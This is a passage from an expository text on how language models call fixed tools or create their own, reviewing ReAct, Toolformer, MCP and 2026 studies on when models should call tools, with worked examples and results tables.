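# Language models that call fixed tools and language models that create their own

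## How a language model calls a tool

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its knowledge is fixed after training, and on its own it cannot look up today's exchange rate or send an email. It can do such things with tools, which are programs outside the model, such as a search engine, a web service or a Python function. The model runs a tool by writing a structured request. An agent is a language model running in a loop, where it acts, reads the result and acts again.

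Models get their tools in two ways. People can supply a fixed tool set, which the model can use but not change. In tool creation, the model writes new functions itself, stores them in a tool library and calls them again on later tasks.

Anyone choosing between the two will want to know how reliable and reproducible the resulting system is. Reliability means how consistently a system gets a task right, including over repeated runs of the same task. A language model usually picks each next word partly by chance, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on another. An average score of 90% can come from a system that solves the same 90% of tasks every time or from one that solves every task 90% of the time. The second system will get a task right eight times in a row about 43% of the time ($0.9^8$, if the runs are independent).

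Reproducibility means that the same setup gives the same result when anyone runs it again later. A system can have either reliability or reproducibility without the other. A program that returns the same wrong answer every time is reproducible but not reliable. A system that answers correctly through a web service that will shut down next month is reliable for now, but nobody will be able to repeat its results after the shutdown.

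### The parts of a call

A tool call involves a schema, a structured request, software that carries out the request, and a result. The schema is a machine-readable description that gives the tool's name, what it does, and its parameters with their types. The developer sends the schemas along with the user's request. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, the company's software inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. The schemas take up space in the model's input, and developers pay for them like any other input text.

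If a tool fits the request, the model writes out the tool's name and a value for each parameter. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's application (or, for some tools, the model company's servers) reads the call, runs the program, appends the result to the conversation as text and sends the conversation back to the model. The model may then call another tool or write its answer, and the application repeats these steps until a response contains no call. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this surrounding code the harness and defines an agent as the model plus its harness.

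The model receives a tool's schema and the results of its calls, but not the tool's code. A misleading description will therefore lead the model to make the wrong calls, even if the function itself has no flaws.

Each application used to connect tools to models in its own way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026), is an open standard that replaces these separate methods. An MCP server offers tools, and any application that follows the protocol can list and call them. The project reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

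The application sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the tools' schemas. To run a tool, the application sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments, and the server replies with text or structured data. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), separates two kinds of error. Calling a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. Invalid input, such as a departure date in the past, produces an execution error that explains the problem. The application should pass that explanation to the model so that it can correct the date and try again.

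### One request, answered three ways

Suppose a user in England asks how many working days there are from 12 November 2026 to 5 January 2027, counting both dates. The answer is 36, because the period has 39 weekdays and three of them are public holidays. These are Christmas Day, New Year's Day, and Monday 28 December, which is a holiday because Boxing Day falls on a Saturday.

A model with no tools has to produce the number from what it learned in training. It may write out the count week by week, and a strong current model will often get the right answer. But nothing outside the model checks the count, and the model could easily include the substitute holiday in one run and miss it in the next.

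Now give the model a tool with this schema:

```json
{
  "name": "count_working_days",
  "description": "Counts working days from start to end, both included. Leaves out weekends and public holidays.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "start":  {"type": "string", "description": "First date, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "end":    {"type": "string", "description": "Last date, YYYY-MM-DD"},
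      "region": {"type": "string", "description": "Place whose public holidays apply"}
    },
    "required": ["start", "end", "region"]
  }
}
```

The model's part shrinks to writing one call:

```json
{"name": "count_working_days",
 "arguments": {"start": "2026-11-12", "end": "2027-01-05", "region": "England"}}
```

The application runs the function, which returns "36", and the model puts that into a sentence. The arithmetic now comes out the same on every run, but the call can still be wrong. If the user never mentions England, the model has to ask or guess. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that some models guess, and that one asked only "What's the weather?" may fill in New York. OpenAI offers a strict mode that forces every call to fit the schema. This prevents malformed calls but not wrong ones, because "Scotland" fits this schema as well as "England" does.

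The third way is for the model to write the function and keep it:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta

def working_days(start, end, holidays=()):
    """Count weekdays from start to end, both included,
    leaving out any date listed in holidays (YYYY-MM-DD)."""
    day, last = date.fromisoformat(start), date.fromisoformat(end)
    off = {date.fromisoformat(h) for h in holidays}
    count = 0
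    while day <= last:
        if day.weekday() < 5 and day not in off:
            count += 1
        day += timedelta(days=1)
    return count
```

The system stores this function with its own schema, and when another user asks about March, the model calls the stored function instead of writing a new one. The main attraction of tool creation is that nobody had to foresee the need. The stored function is as repeatable as the supplied one, but it may be wrong. This version relies on the caller to supply the holidays, so a later call that omits the list will return 39 without a warning. People also write flawed tools, but a supplied tool has usually had a human author who could test it before any model used it. Here the same model may have written, evaluated and saved the function, and any mistake in it then recurs in every task that calls it.

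### ReAct: thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method behind the loop that most agents run. It was already known that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers had also built models that issued actions, such as search queries or moves in a game. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", combined the reasoning steps and the actions in a single stream of text.

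In Yao and colleagues' formal statement of the idea, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ at step $t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which assigns each possible action a probability based on the context so far, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. Ordinarily the actions come from a set $A$ that the environment accepts. ReAct enlarges this set to $\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of all language. An action from $\mathcal{L}$, called a thought, does not affect the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, so the model can draw on it in everything it writes afterwards.

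In the ReAct paper's question-answering tests, the model had three actions on Wikipedia. `search` returned the first five sentences of a page, or a list of similar titles if the page didn't exist. `lookup` returned the next sentence on the page containing a given string, and `finish` submitted an answer. One example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The model searches for the orogeny and looks up "eastern sector", which leads to the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" is ambiguous, so it searches for the High Plains in the United States, finds the range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet and submits it. In the ReAct version, the model writes a thought before each action, noting what the last observation established and what is still missing.

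The main experiments involved no training. The team put such worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used six for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, where the model must label a claim as supported, refuted or undecidable from Wikipedia. They made the baselines by deleting parts of the same examples, so the prompts differed only in those parts.

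| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, falling back on the majority vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best specially trained system of the time | 67.5 | 89.5 |

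These results are modest for such a widely used method. ReAct beat acting without thoughts on both sets, but on HotpotQA it scored slightly below a model that just answered the question. Hybrids of ReAct and majority voting scored best. One switched from ReAct to voting when ReAct ran out of steps, and the other switched from voting to ReAct when fewer than half of the sampled answers agreed. With three to five samples, the hybrids matched the score that majority voting alone needed 21 samples to reach.

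The errors are more informative than the scores. The team sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers each from ReAct and plain chain of thought, and sorted all 200 by hand.

| | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Of the correct answers:* invented facts or reasoning along the way | 6% | 14% |
| *Of the wrong answers:* invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in a loop | 47% | 16% |
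| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Answer right, but worded differently from the label | 29% | 28% |

Each group had only fifty answers, but a gap of 0 against 56% is unlikely to be due to chance. With a tool to consult, the model stopped making up facts but reasoned worse, often repeating the same thought and action. It also became dependent on the tool, and an empty search result tended to disrupt the steps that followed. The model followed a single path, a weakness that ToolLLM, a 2023 system for calling thousands of web services, later addressed.

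ReAct did better on tasks that consisted of taking actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent must find and handle objects in a simulated house, sometimes over more than 50 steps. On 134 unseen games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts and 37% for BUTLER, an earlier system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. WebShop is a mock store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that meets a written request. ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% for prompting with actions alone and about 29% for each of the two trained baselines. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time.

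The 71% came from the best of six prompts that Yao and colleagues built for each task type by permuting two out of three worked examples. The six averaged 57%, and the worst scored 48%. With the model and games unchanged, the choice and order of two examples moved the result by as much as 23 points. Yao and colleagues see the results as a sign of robustness, because even the worst ReAct prompt beat the best rival. That is reasonable, but a developer has to pick a prompt before seeing the results, so the 57% average is a better guide to how reliable the method will be.

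In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested altered versions of the ALFWorld prompts. When they moved all the thoughts in the examples ahead of the actions, three of their four models improved, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose from 27.6% to 46.6%. They then replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that carried no information about the task. Two models improved by different amounts, one got slightly worse, and Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. Their other finding is harder to dispute. Success rates collapsed when the worked examples came from a different kind of household task than the one being tested, even though the house and the permitted actions were the same.

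This undermines the explanation of ReAct's gains, and with it the hope that two examples teach a general skill. It doesn't count against the loop itself, because every variant that Verma and colleagues tried still acted, observed and acted again. Plain ReAct, their baseline, scored between 23% and 57% with their models, while Yao and colleagues had reported 78% with the older GPT-3. The setups differed in more than the model, so this isn't a clean failure to replicate, but it does suggest that the scores depended heavily on details.

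Reproducibility was a problem from the start, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged. Outsiders could not use PaLM, so the team published its prompts and added runs on GPT-3, along with the code for those runs. The tool's results could also change over time. For one HotpotQA question about the size of a hotel, ReAct found the current figure on the live web but was marked wrong because the hotel had grown since the answer key was written.

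### From prompting to training

These numbers are out of date. Developers no longer need worked examples to get a model to call a tool, because the companies that build models now train them to do it. Yao and colleagues had already tried this on a small scale through fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. On the smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four methods with prompting alone, but the best after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful ReAct runs. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version also outperformed the 62-billion-parameter version prompted with any of the four methods. In 2023, Toolformer trained a model to place its own calls.

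Current training methods have more stages. *MidTool* (2026) starts from two small open models and adds tool use in the middle of training, before any fine-tuning. It then fine-tunes them on 100,000 examples and optionally applies reinforcement learning in 526 artificial environments. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

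Much of the practice material is synthetic. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, describes a pipeline that turns the name of a field, such as flight booking, into a working set of tools. The pipeline maps which tools need another tool's output as input, and draws tasks as paths through that map, so no task can require a tool that does not exist. Live MCP servers proved too unstable for training at scale, so a second language model simulates some of the tools by reading the documentation, checking the arguments against the schema and making up a plausible reply.

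This makes the work harder to repeat. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reviewed the technical reports for Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and others, and found that synthetic data was at the core of their reinforcement learning but that the developers had neither released the data nor described in detail how they made it. Outsiders can run the finished models because the weights are public, but they cannot reproduce the training.

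Training also makes a model better at calling particular tools. For a few common jobs, such as running shell commands or editing files, Anthropic publishes schemas and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent custom tools and recovers from errors better. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large, a model that creates its own tools is at some disadvantage, because it has not been trained on their schemas.

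### A fixed set and a changing one

The notation from ReAct extends to both approaches. Write the tool set as $T = \{(s_1, f_1), \ldots, (s_n, f_n)\}$, where $s_i$ is a tool's schema and $f_i$ the program behind it. With a fixed set, the agent follows a policy

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t, T)$$

and learning can change only $\theta$, the model's parameters. The model gets better at choosing tools and filling in arguments. $T$ stays as people made it.

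With tool creation, $T$ carries an index for time. After the $k$-th task the system updates its library,

$$T_{k+1} = U(T_k, h_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the record of that task and $U$ is a procedure, run at least partly by the model, that can add a tool, rewrite one or delete one. The policy for the next task is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t, T_{k+1})$. Behaviour can now change from one task to the next while $\theta$ stays exactly as it was.

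MCP lets a server's owner add or remove tools at any time, and the server can notify applications when this happens. The tool set still counts as fixed here because the model did not make the change. A model that writes a program for a single action and then discards it has not created a tool, since its tool set stays the same ($T_{k+1} = T_k$).

With a fixed set of tools, a correct answer requires a good call and a correct $f_i$, which people can test once, in advance. When the model creates its own tools, the quality of $f_i$ also depends on the model, and each update can make it better or worse.

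Results are harder to reproduce with tool creation than with fixed tools. Repeating a result obtained with fixed tools requires the same model and prompt, the same programs, and the same data behind them. With tool creation, it also requires the library $T_k$ as it was when the result was produced. Rerunning the system from an empty library may not recreate $T_k$, because its contents depend on which tasks came first and on chance each time the model wrote a function. Saving a copy of the library with every result solves this problem. If the model is not allowed to edit the saved $T_k$, it is a fixed tool set, and anyone can test it as one.

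## Deciding whether to call a tool at all

At every step, an agent with a fixed tool set has to choose between calling a tool and going on without one. It can overuse tools, for example by searching the web for the capital of France, which wastes time and money and may introduce a mistake from a bad page. It can also underuse them, for example by multiplying two twelve-digit numbers without its calculator, in which case it will almost certainly get the product wrong. The studies below mostly give the model one suitable tool or a handful of them, so it does not yet have to pick the right one among thousands.

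### Toolformer: keep the calls that help

With ReAct, people wrote worked examples that showed a model when to act. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, let the model's own predictions settle which calls were worth making. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. The training material was ordinary web text, which the method annotates in four steps:

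1. The model reads a text, together with a prompt that shows a few sample calls. At each position it computes the probability that a call should start there. It keeps the most probable positions and writes several candidate calls for each.
2. Software runs all the candidates and records the results.
3. A filter throws out the calls that did not help.
4. The team fine-tunes the model on the same texts with the surviving calls written into them.

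The filter is the original part. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the text, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a text $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and a candidate call at position $i$, the loss is

$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \, \log p_M(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1}).$$

$\mathbf{z}$ is whatever the team places before the text, and $p_M$ is the probability that the model $M$ gives to the actual token $x_j$ after reading $\mathbf{z}$ and all the earlier tokens. The weights $w$ fall from 1/3 on the first token after the call to 1/15 on the fifth and are zero after that, so a call's score depends only on how well the model predicts those five tokens.

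The filter then compares two losses:

$$L_i^+ = L_i(e(c_i, r_i)), \qquad L_i^- = \min\big(L_i(\varepsilon),\; L_i(e(c_i, \varepsilon))\big).$$

The expression $e(c_i, r_i)$ stands for the call $c_i$ written out with its result $r_i$, and $\varepsilon$ stands for nothing. So $L_i^+$ is the loss when the model sees both the call and the result. $L_i^-$ is the loss with no call or with a call that has no result, whichever is lower. The second option matters because a question alone can hint at what comes next ("In which state is Scranton?"), and the tool should get no credit for the hint. The call survives if

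$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \geq \tau_f,$$

where $\tau_f$ is a threshold. The weights add up to one, so a threshold of 1 requires the next few words to become about 2.7 times as probable on (weighted, geometric) average.

One training text gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. A call to look up the river's length returned that figure and lowered the loss by 2.08, raising the probability eightfold. In a text about hospital patients, the model divided 85 by 23 for no good reason, and the loss rose slightly. But the filter makes mistakes. An advertisement for a "fast train to success" prompted a search that returned a passage about a 1971 pop single, yet the call still lowered the loss by 0.92. A stricter threshold removes such noise but leaves less data. Raising the threshold $\tau_f$ from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of training texts with calculator calls from 3,680 to 138.

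The trained model solved 40.4% of the problems in ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, compared with 7.5% for plain GPT-J and 14.0% for the much larger GPT-3. It called the calculator on almost every maths problem, partly because of a rule that Schick and colleagues added after training. The rule made the model start a call whenever the call marker was among its ten most likely next tokens, not only when it was the most likely. On WebQuestions, a factual test, the rule raised the share of questions on which the model called a tool from 8.5% to 100%, and its score from 19.3% to 26.3%.

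The model had learned to call tools too rarely, and the fix was to make it call them nearly always. But its original choices were somewhat selective. On a set of missing-fact questions, it got 44.3% right where it chose not to call, while the same model with tools switched off got only 34.9% right overall, so it tended to skip calls on questions it could answer anyway. The looser rule removed this pattern. Schick and colleagues also report that small changes in wording often changed whether the model made a call, and that the method doesn't account for how much computation a call takes.

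### What a call is worth

Toolformer's filter asks whether a result makes the next words easier to predict. A user cares about something else, namely whether the answer is more likely to be right and whether the improvement is worth paying for. The value of a call on a question $x$ is

$$V(x) = p_1(x) - p_0(x) - c,$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of a correct answer with the tool, $p_0$ is the chance without it, and $c$ is the cost of the call in the same units. A cost of 0.02 means that the user would give up two percentage points of accuracy to save one call. The agent should call when $V$ is positive. (An agent that can write new tools has a third option, whose costs and benefits are spread over later tasks.)

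Suppose an agent with a search tool receives 100 questions of four kinds. All the numbers here are invented.

| Kind of question | Number | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $V$ if $c = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a large country | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Population of a small town | 30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | +0.53 |
| Ending of a novel that the film version changed | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| A figure that nobody has published | 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

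An agent that never searches can expect 68.0 correct answers. One that always searches can expect 83.6, or 81.6 after subtracting a penalty of 0.02 for each of its 100 calls. One that searches only for the small towns can expect 84.5, or 83.9 after subtracting the same penalty for each of its 30 calls. With this penalty, always searching is nearly as good as choosing perfectly, which explains why a crude rule worked well for Toolformer. If the penalty were 0.20 per call, always searching would score 63.6, less than never searching, while the selective agent would still score 78.5.

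In the last row of the table, the model needs help with the unpublished figure, but the tool can't provide it. Need depends only on the model and the question, while the gain from calling the tool also depends on the tool and on how the model uses the result.

### How far models' choices fall from the best ones

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured these quantities by running each model without the tool, with the tool required on every question, and with the model free to choose. Comparing the first two conditions shows where the tool helps, and the third shows whether the model calls it in those cases.

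In the main task, models had web search as their tool and described 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real chats. Another language model checked the claims in each description and scored its factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The percentages in brackets are the share of questions on which the model searched.

| Model | No tool | Always tool | Own choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
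| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

The models' own choices scored 0.05 to 0.18 below the best choices. Compared with the best policy, four models searched too often and three too rarely. Mistral never searched, and scored 0.13 lower than it would have by always searching. No model in the table scored higher by choosing for itself than by always searching, so the only benefit of choosing, where there was one, was fewer calls.

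The last column needs some caution because it takes the higher score from the two runs, with or without the tool, for each question, and some of those wins are luck. If a model that is right 85% of the time answered every question twice, with independent errors, taking the better answer each time would give a score of about 98% without any tool. Wu and colleagues do call the column an upper bound that no real system could reach. They ran the open models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from word choice, but GPT-5.5 does not offer that setting. For GPT-5.5, which gained just 0.01 from always searching, a good part of the apparent gap of 0.09 may be noise.

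For GPT-OSS-120B, 44% of the 350 descriptions that were poor or middling without search moved up to a better band with it, but 32% of the 150 that were already good got worse. Search results can be irrelevant, and a model may replace correct facts with something it has just read.

Calling a tool can make a model less accurate even when the tool is never wrong. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with very large numbers, Llama3.2-3B called a calculator on 97% of the problems and got 2% of them right. When Wu and colleagues let it use the calculator on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. The small model often failed to work the calculator's correct results into an answer.

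### Reading the need from hidden states

Wu and colleagues asked models whether they needed help, and the answers were a poor guide both to whether they needed it and to what they then did. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help.

A better signal lies inside the model. While it processes a prompt, a language model computes long lists of numbers for each token, called hidden states, from which it then produces its output. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested whether these numbers reveal that a question is beyond the model's unaided ability. For this they built When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 small environments in three groups:

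- In the computation group, the model has to judge whether numbers are too large to handle unaided. The tasks run from 20 + 20 to products of twelve-digit numbers.
- The knowledge group runs from the year of the first Moon landing to the dates of invented treaties, which no model can have seen in training.
- The execution group asks the model to follow a procedure without slipping, from a one-line program to one with dozens of steps.

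Each group has five environments that need a single lookup or calculation and one that chains three together. Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Without tools, the six models tested solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. All the tools run on the user's machine and return fixed results, and a program checks the answers. This makes the benchmark far easier to reproduce than one that depends on live web search.

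Without guidance on when to call tools, the models called them too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" made little difference. Telling them that tools were expensive did reduce calls, but the models also skipped calls they needed. Averaged over the six models, making one fewer call per task would have lowered accuracy by 11 points on easy tasks and 32 points on hard ones. Making the models first reason about whether they needed a tool hurt some of them even more. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

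Sun and colleagues then trained a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a fixed weight, adds everything up and turns the sum into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The hidden state comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. To get training labels, the team made each model answer 900 tasks without tools and marked a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. When the probe scored two randomly chosen new tasks, one that needed a tool and one that didn't, it gave the first a higher score 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

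The software acts on this signal by writing the first sentence of the model's reply. If $\hat{p}$ is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins with a statement that the model needs a tool. The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite. With a higher threshold, the model skips more calls. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the results follow the rule given here.) With the threshold at 0.5, calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

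| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with probe (%) | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2 | 88.3 | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 | 88.5 | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 | 92.4 | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1 | 90.1 | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 69.7 | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 88.3 | −34% |

The average of 1.7 includes a loss of nearly ten points for one model and a gain of five for another, so anyone who wants to use the method would have to test it on their own model first.

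It is also unclear what the probe detects. Hard tasks in When2Tool contain huge numbers or unfamiliar names, and a probe could learn to spot these surface cues. Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one comparable setting it did worse than the original (82.2% against 84.8%, with about the same number of calls), but they concede that this does not rule out surface cues. When they applied the original probe to six sets of ordinary factual questions without retraining it, its ranking accuracy dropped to between 67% and 80%. Retraining the probe on each set let the method cut searches by about half on three of the six, with slightly higher accuracy, but on Natural Questions it lost 2.8 points of accuracy and saved only 6% of searches. These figures use the best threshold for each set, which a developer would not know in advance.

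I take the title's "already know" to mean only that the hidden state carries usable information about whether the model needs a tool. It carries much less information about whether a call would help. Wu and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they trained their own small classifiers on hidden states. Their predictor of need usually improved the models' choices, while their predictor of whether a call would help was little better than the models' own decisions. That makes sense, because a model can't tell from the prompt what a search engine will return. Both methods also require access to the hidden states, which the sellers of closed models do not normally provide.

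### Rewards for the right calls

A developer who can train the model may prefer to change how it decides whether to call a tool. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Spurious Tool Use* that a model trained this way can learn to call a tool in response to an irrelevant cue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 factual questions that benefit from web search and 500 maths problems that benefit from Python. In some training runs, they put a meaningless tag that looked like a web index entry in front of every factual question. When they later put the same tag in front of simple maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% when the tag was absent.

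The model had learned to search when it saw the tag. Training did not discourage this, because a model can run a needless search, ignore the result and still receive the full reward. With a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, the effect appeared when at least 80% of the examples carrying the cue were search questions, but not at 70%. Adding tags that suggested programming to the maths problems led to little needless use of Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got better at the maths during training, though two kinds of task are weak evidence for a general rule.

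Their remedy is a penalty for each unnecessary call:

$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} + \sum_t r_t^{\text{nec}}, \qquad r_t^{\text{nec}} = \begin{cases} -0.5 & \text{if the judge finds call } t \text{ unnecessary,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so two unnecessary calls cancel the reward for a correct answer. The judge is another language model, GPT-5 Nano. With the penalty, searches on maths problems dropped to between 0% and 0.3%, with or without the tag, and accuracy held steady or improved.

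Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on maths problems, where the model never needs to search. The penalty appears to eliminate needless searches, but the numbers would be the same if the model had stopped searching altogether. To rule that out, they would have to show that it still searches on factual questions that require it. They also trained each version only once, so the results don't show how much the numbers would vary between training runs.

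In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study more than the choice between calling a tool and answering directly. They used When2Call, a benchmark in which the model can also ask the user for missing information or admit that it can't help with the tools available. For example, if a user wants a flight but gives no date, the model should ask for one, but if its only tool reports the weather, it should say that it can't help.

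Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more confident in its wrong decisions as well as its right ones. The measure of confidence was perplexity, which is 1 when the model gives its own output a probability of 100% and rises as the output becomes less probable. The perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5% before training and by 70.2% after it, so a developer could no longer use low confidence as a warning sign.

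Their method, TRUST, adds up three rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{ans}} + c \cdot R_{\text{cls}}.$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards output in the required format and $R_{\text{ans}}$ rewards a reply that agrees with the reference answer. $R_{\text{cls}}$ is for the choice among the four options. The right option earns 3 and a wrong one earns 1, except that a near miss earns 2. The factor $c$ (no relation to the cost of a call above) depends on how sure the model is of the right decision compared with a wrong one:

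$$c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{0.1}\right), \qquad m = \text{perplexity of the wrong decision} - \text{perplexity of the right one}.$$

If the two perplexities are equal, $c$ is 0.5 and the right option is worth 1.5. If the wrong decision's perplexity is higher by 0.1, $c$ is 0.73 and the right option is worth about 2.2.

| Qwen3-4B-Thinking on When2Call | Accuracy (%) | Unsupported tool calls (%) | False direct answers (%) |
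|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 |
| Trained with $c$ fixed at 1 | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 |
| Trained with TRUST | 80.8 | 17.8 | 5.1 |

The middle row is the main ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Fixing $c$ at 1 lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, more than removing either the format reward or the answer reward. With the full method, the overlap between right and wrong decisions also returned to 35.3%. Training without $c$ nearly eliminated unsupported calls but led the model to make up more answers. TRUST reduced false answers to 5.1%, with three times as many unsupported calls. Which is better depends on whether an unsupported call or a made-up answer does more harm.

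Two details of the reward are odd. The near miss that earns 2 includes answering directly when a tool was needed, one of the failures the method is meant to prevent. Also, as the formula is written, $c$ is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so $c$ cannot favour one reply over another for being more certain. It can only change how much the choice of option counts relative to format and wording. The ablation is good evidence that the factor helps, but the formula does not support Zhou and colleagues' explanation that it pushes right and wrong decisions apart.

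### Letting another model judge the need

The penalty in *Spurious Tool Use* depends on the accuracy of GPT-5 Nano, which receives the question, the type of tool and the tool's input, and judges whether "a competent model" could have answered correctly without the call. That standard is wrong for a weak learner. On When2Tool's easy tasks, Qwen3-32B solved 83% without tools and Qwen3-1.7B solved 37%. A judge applying that standard would call most of those tasks solvable without tools and penalise the smaller model for calls it needs.

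The instructions also classify double-checking as unnecessary, but in a system that has to be right every time, the tool's purpose may be to check answers that are already 90% certain.

Suppose a call raises the chance of a correct answer by $g$, and the judge wrongly penalises it with probability $e$. The expected change in reward is $g - 0.5e$. A call that adds 20 percentage points therefore lowers the expected reward if the judge penalises it more than 40% of the time, and a call that adds 5 points does so above 10%. The model will then learn to leave out useful calls. Approving an unnecessary call does less harm, since it only leaves that call unpenalised. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the judge was right. Models assess their own need for tools poorly, so there is little reason to assume that one can assess another's need from the question alone. A hosted judge also makes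 results harder to reproduce, because its owner can change or withdraw it.

*ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether each question needs tools. Its model answers questions about images and can use tools for reading text, finding objects and counting. Before reinforcement learning, the model tried each question 16 times without tools. If it succeeded at most eight times, it tried eight more times with tools available but optional. Successful tool use earned a bonus of 0.5 on questions that the model got right at least twice with tools and at most once without them in this second round. The bonus was 0.2 if the evidence that tools were needed was weaker, and there was no bonus for questions the model could usually answer unaided.

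The comparisons support the idea. With no reward for tool use, the model's calls fell to zero during training, because its code often failed and answering directly was safer. The opposite happened in *Spurious Tool Use*, where the reward also depended on the final answer but a pointless search did no harm. With the same bonus of 0.2 on every question, the model made more useless calls and did worse than the full method on all nine benchmarks, by up to 18 points.

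Measuring whether questions need a tool takes up to 24 attempts each and works only when the correct answer is known, while a judge needs a single query and no answer key. Mao and colleagues also measured need only once and kept the labels fixed. As training improves the model, it stops needing a tool for some questions, but the bonus still rewards calling one.

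## Learning to call tools from a large catalogue

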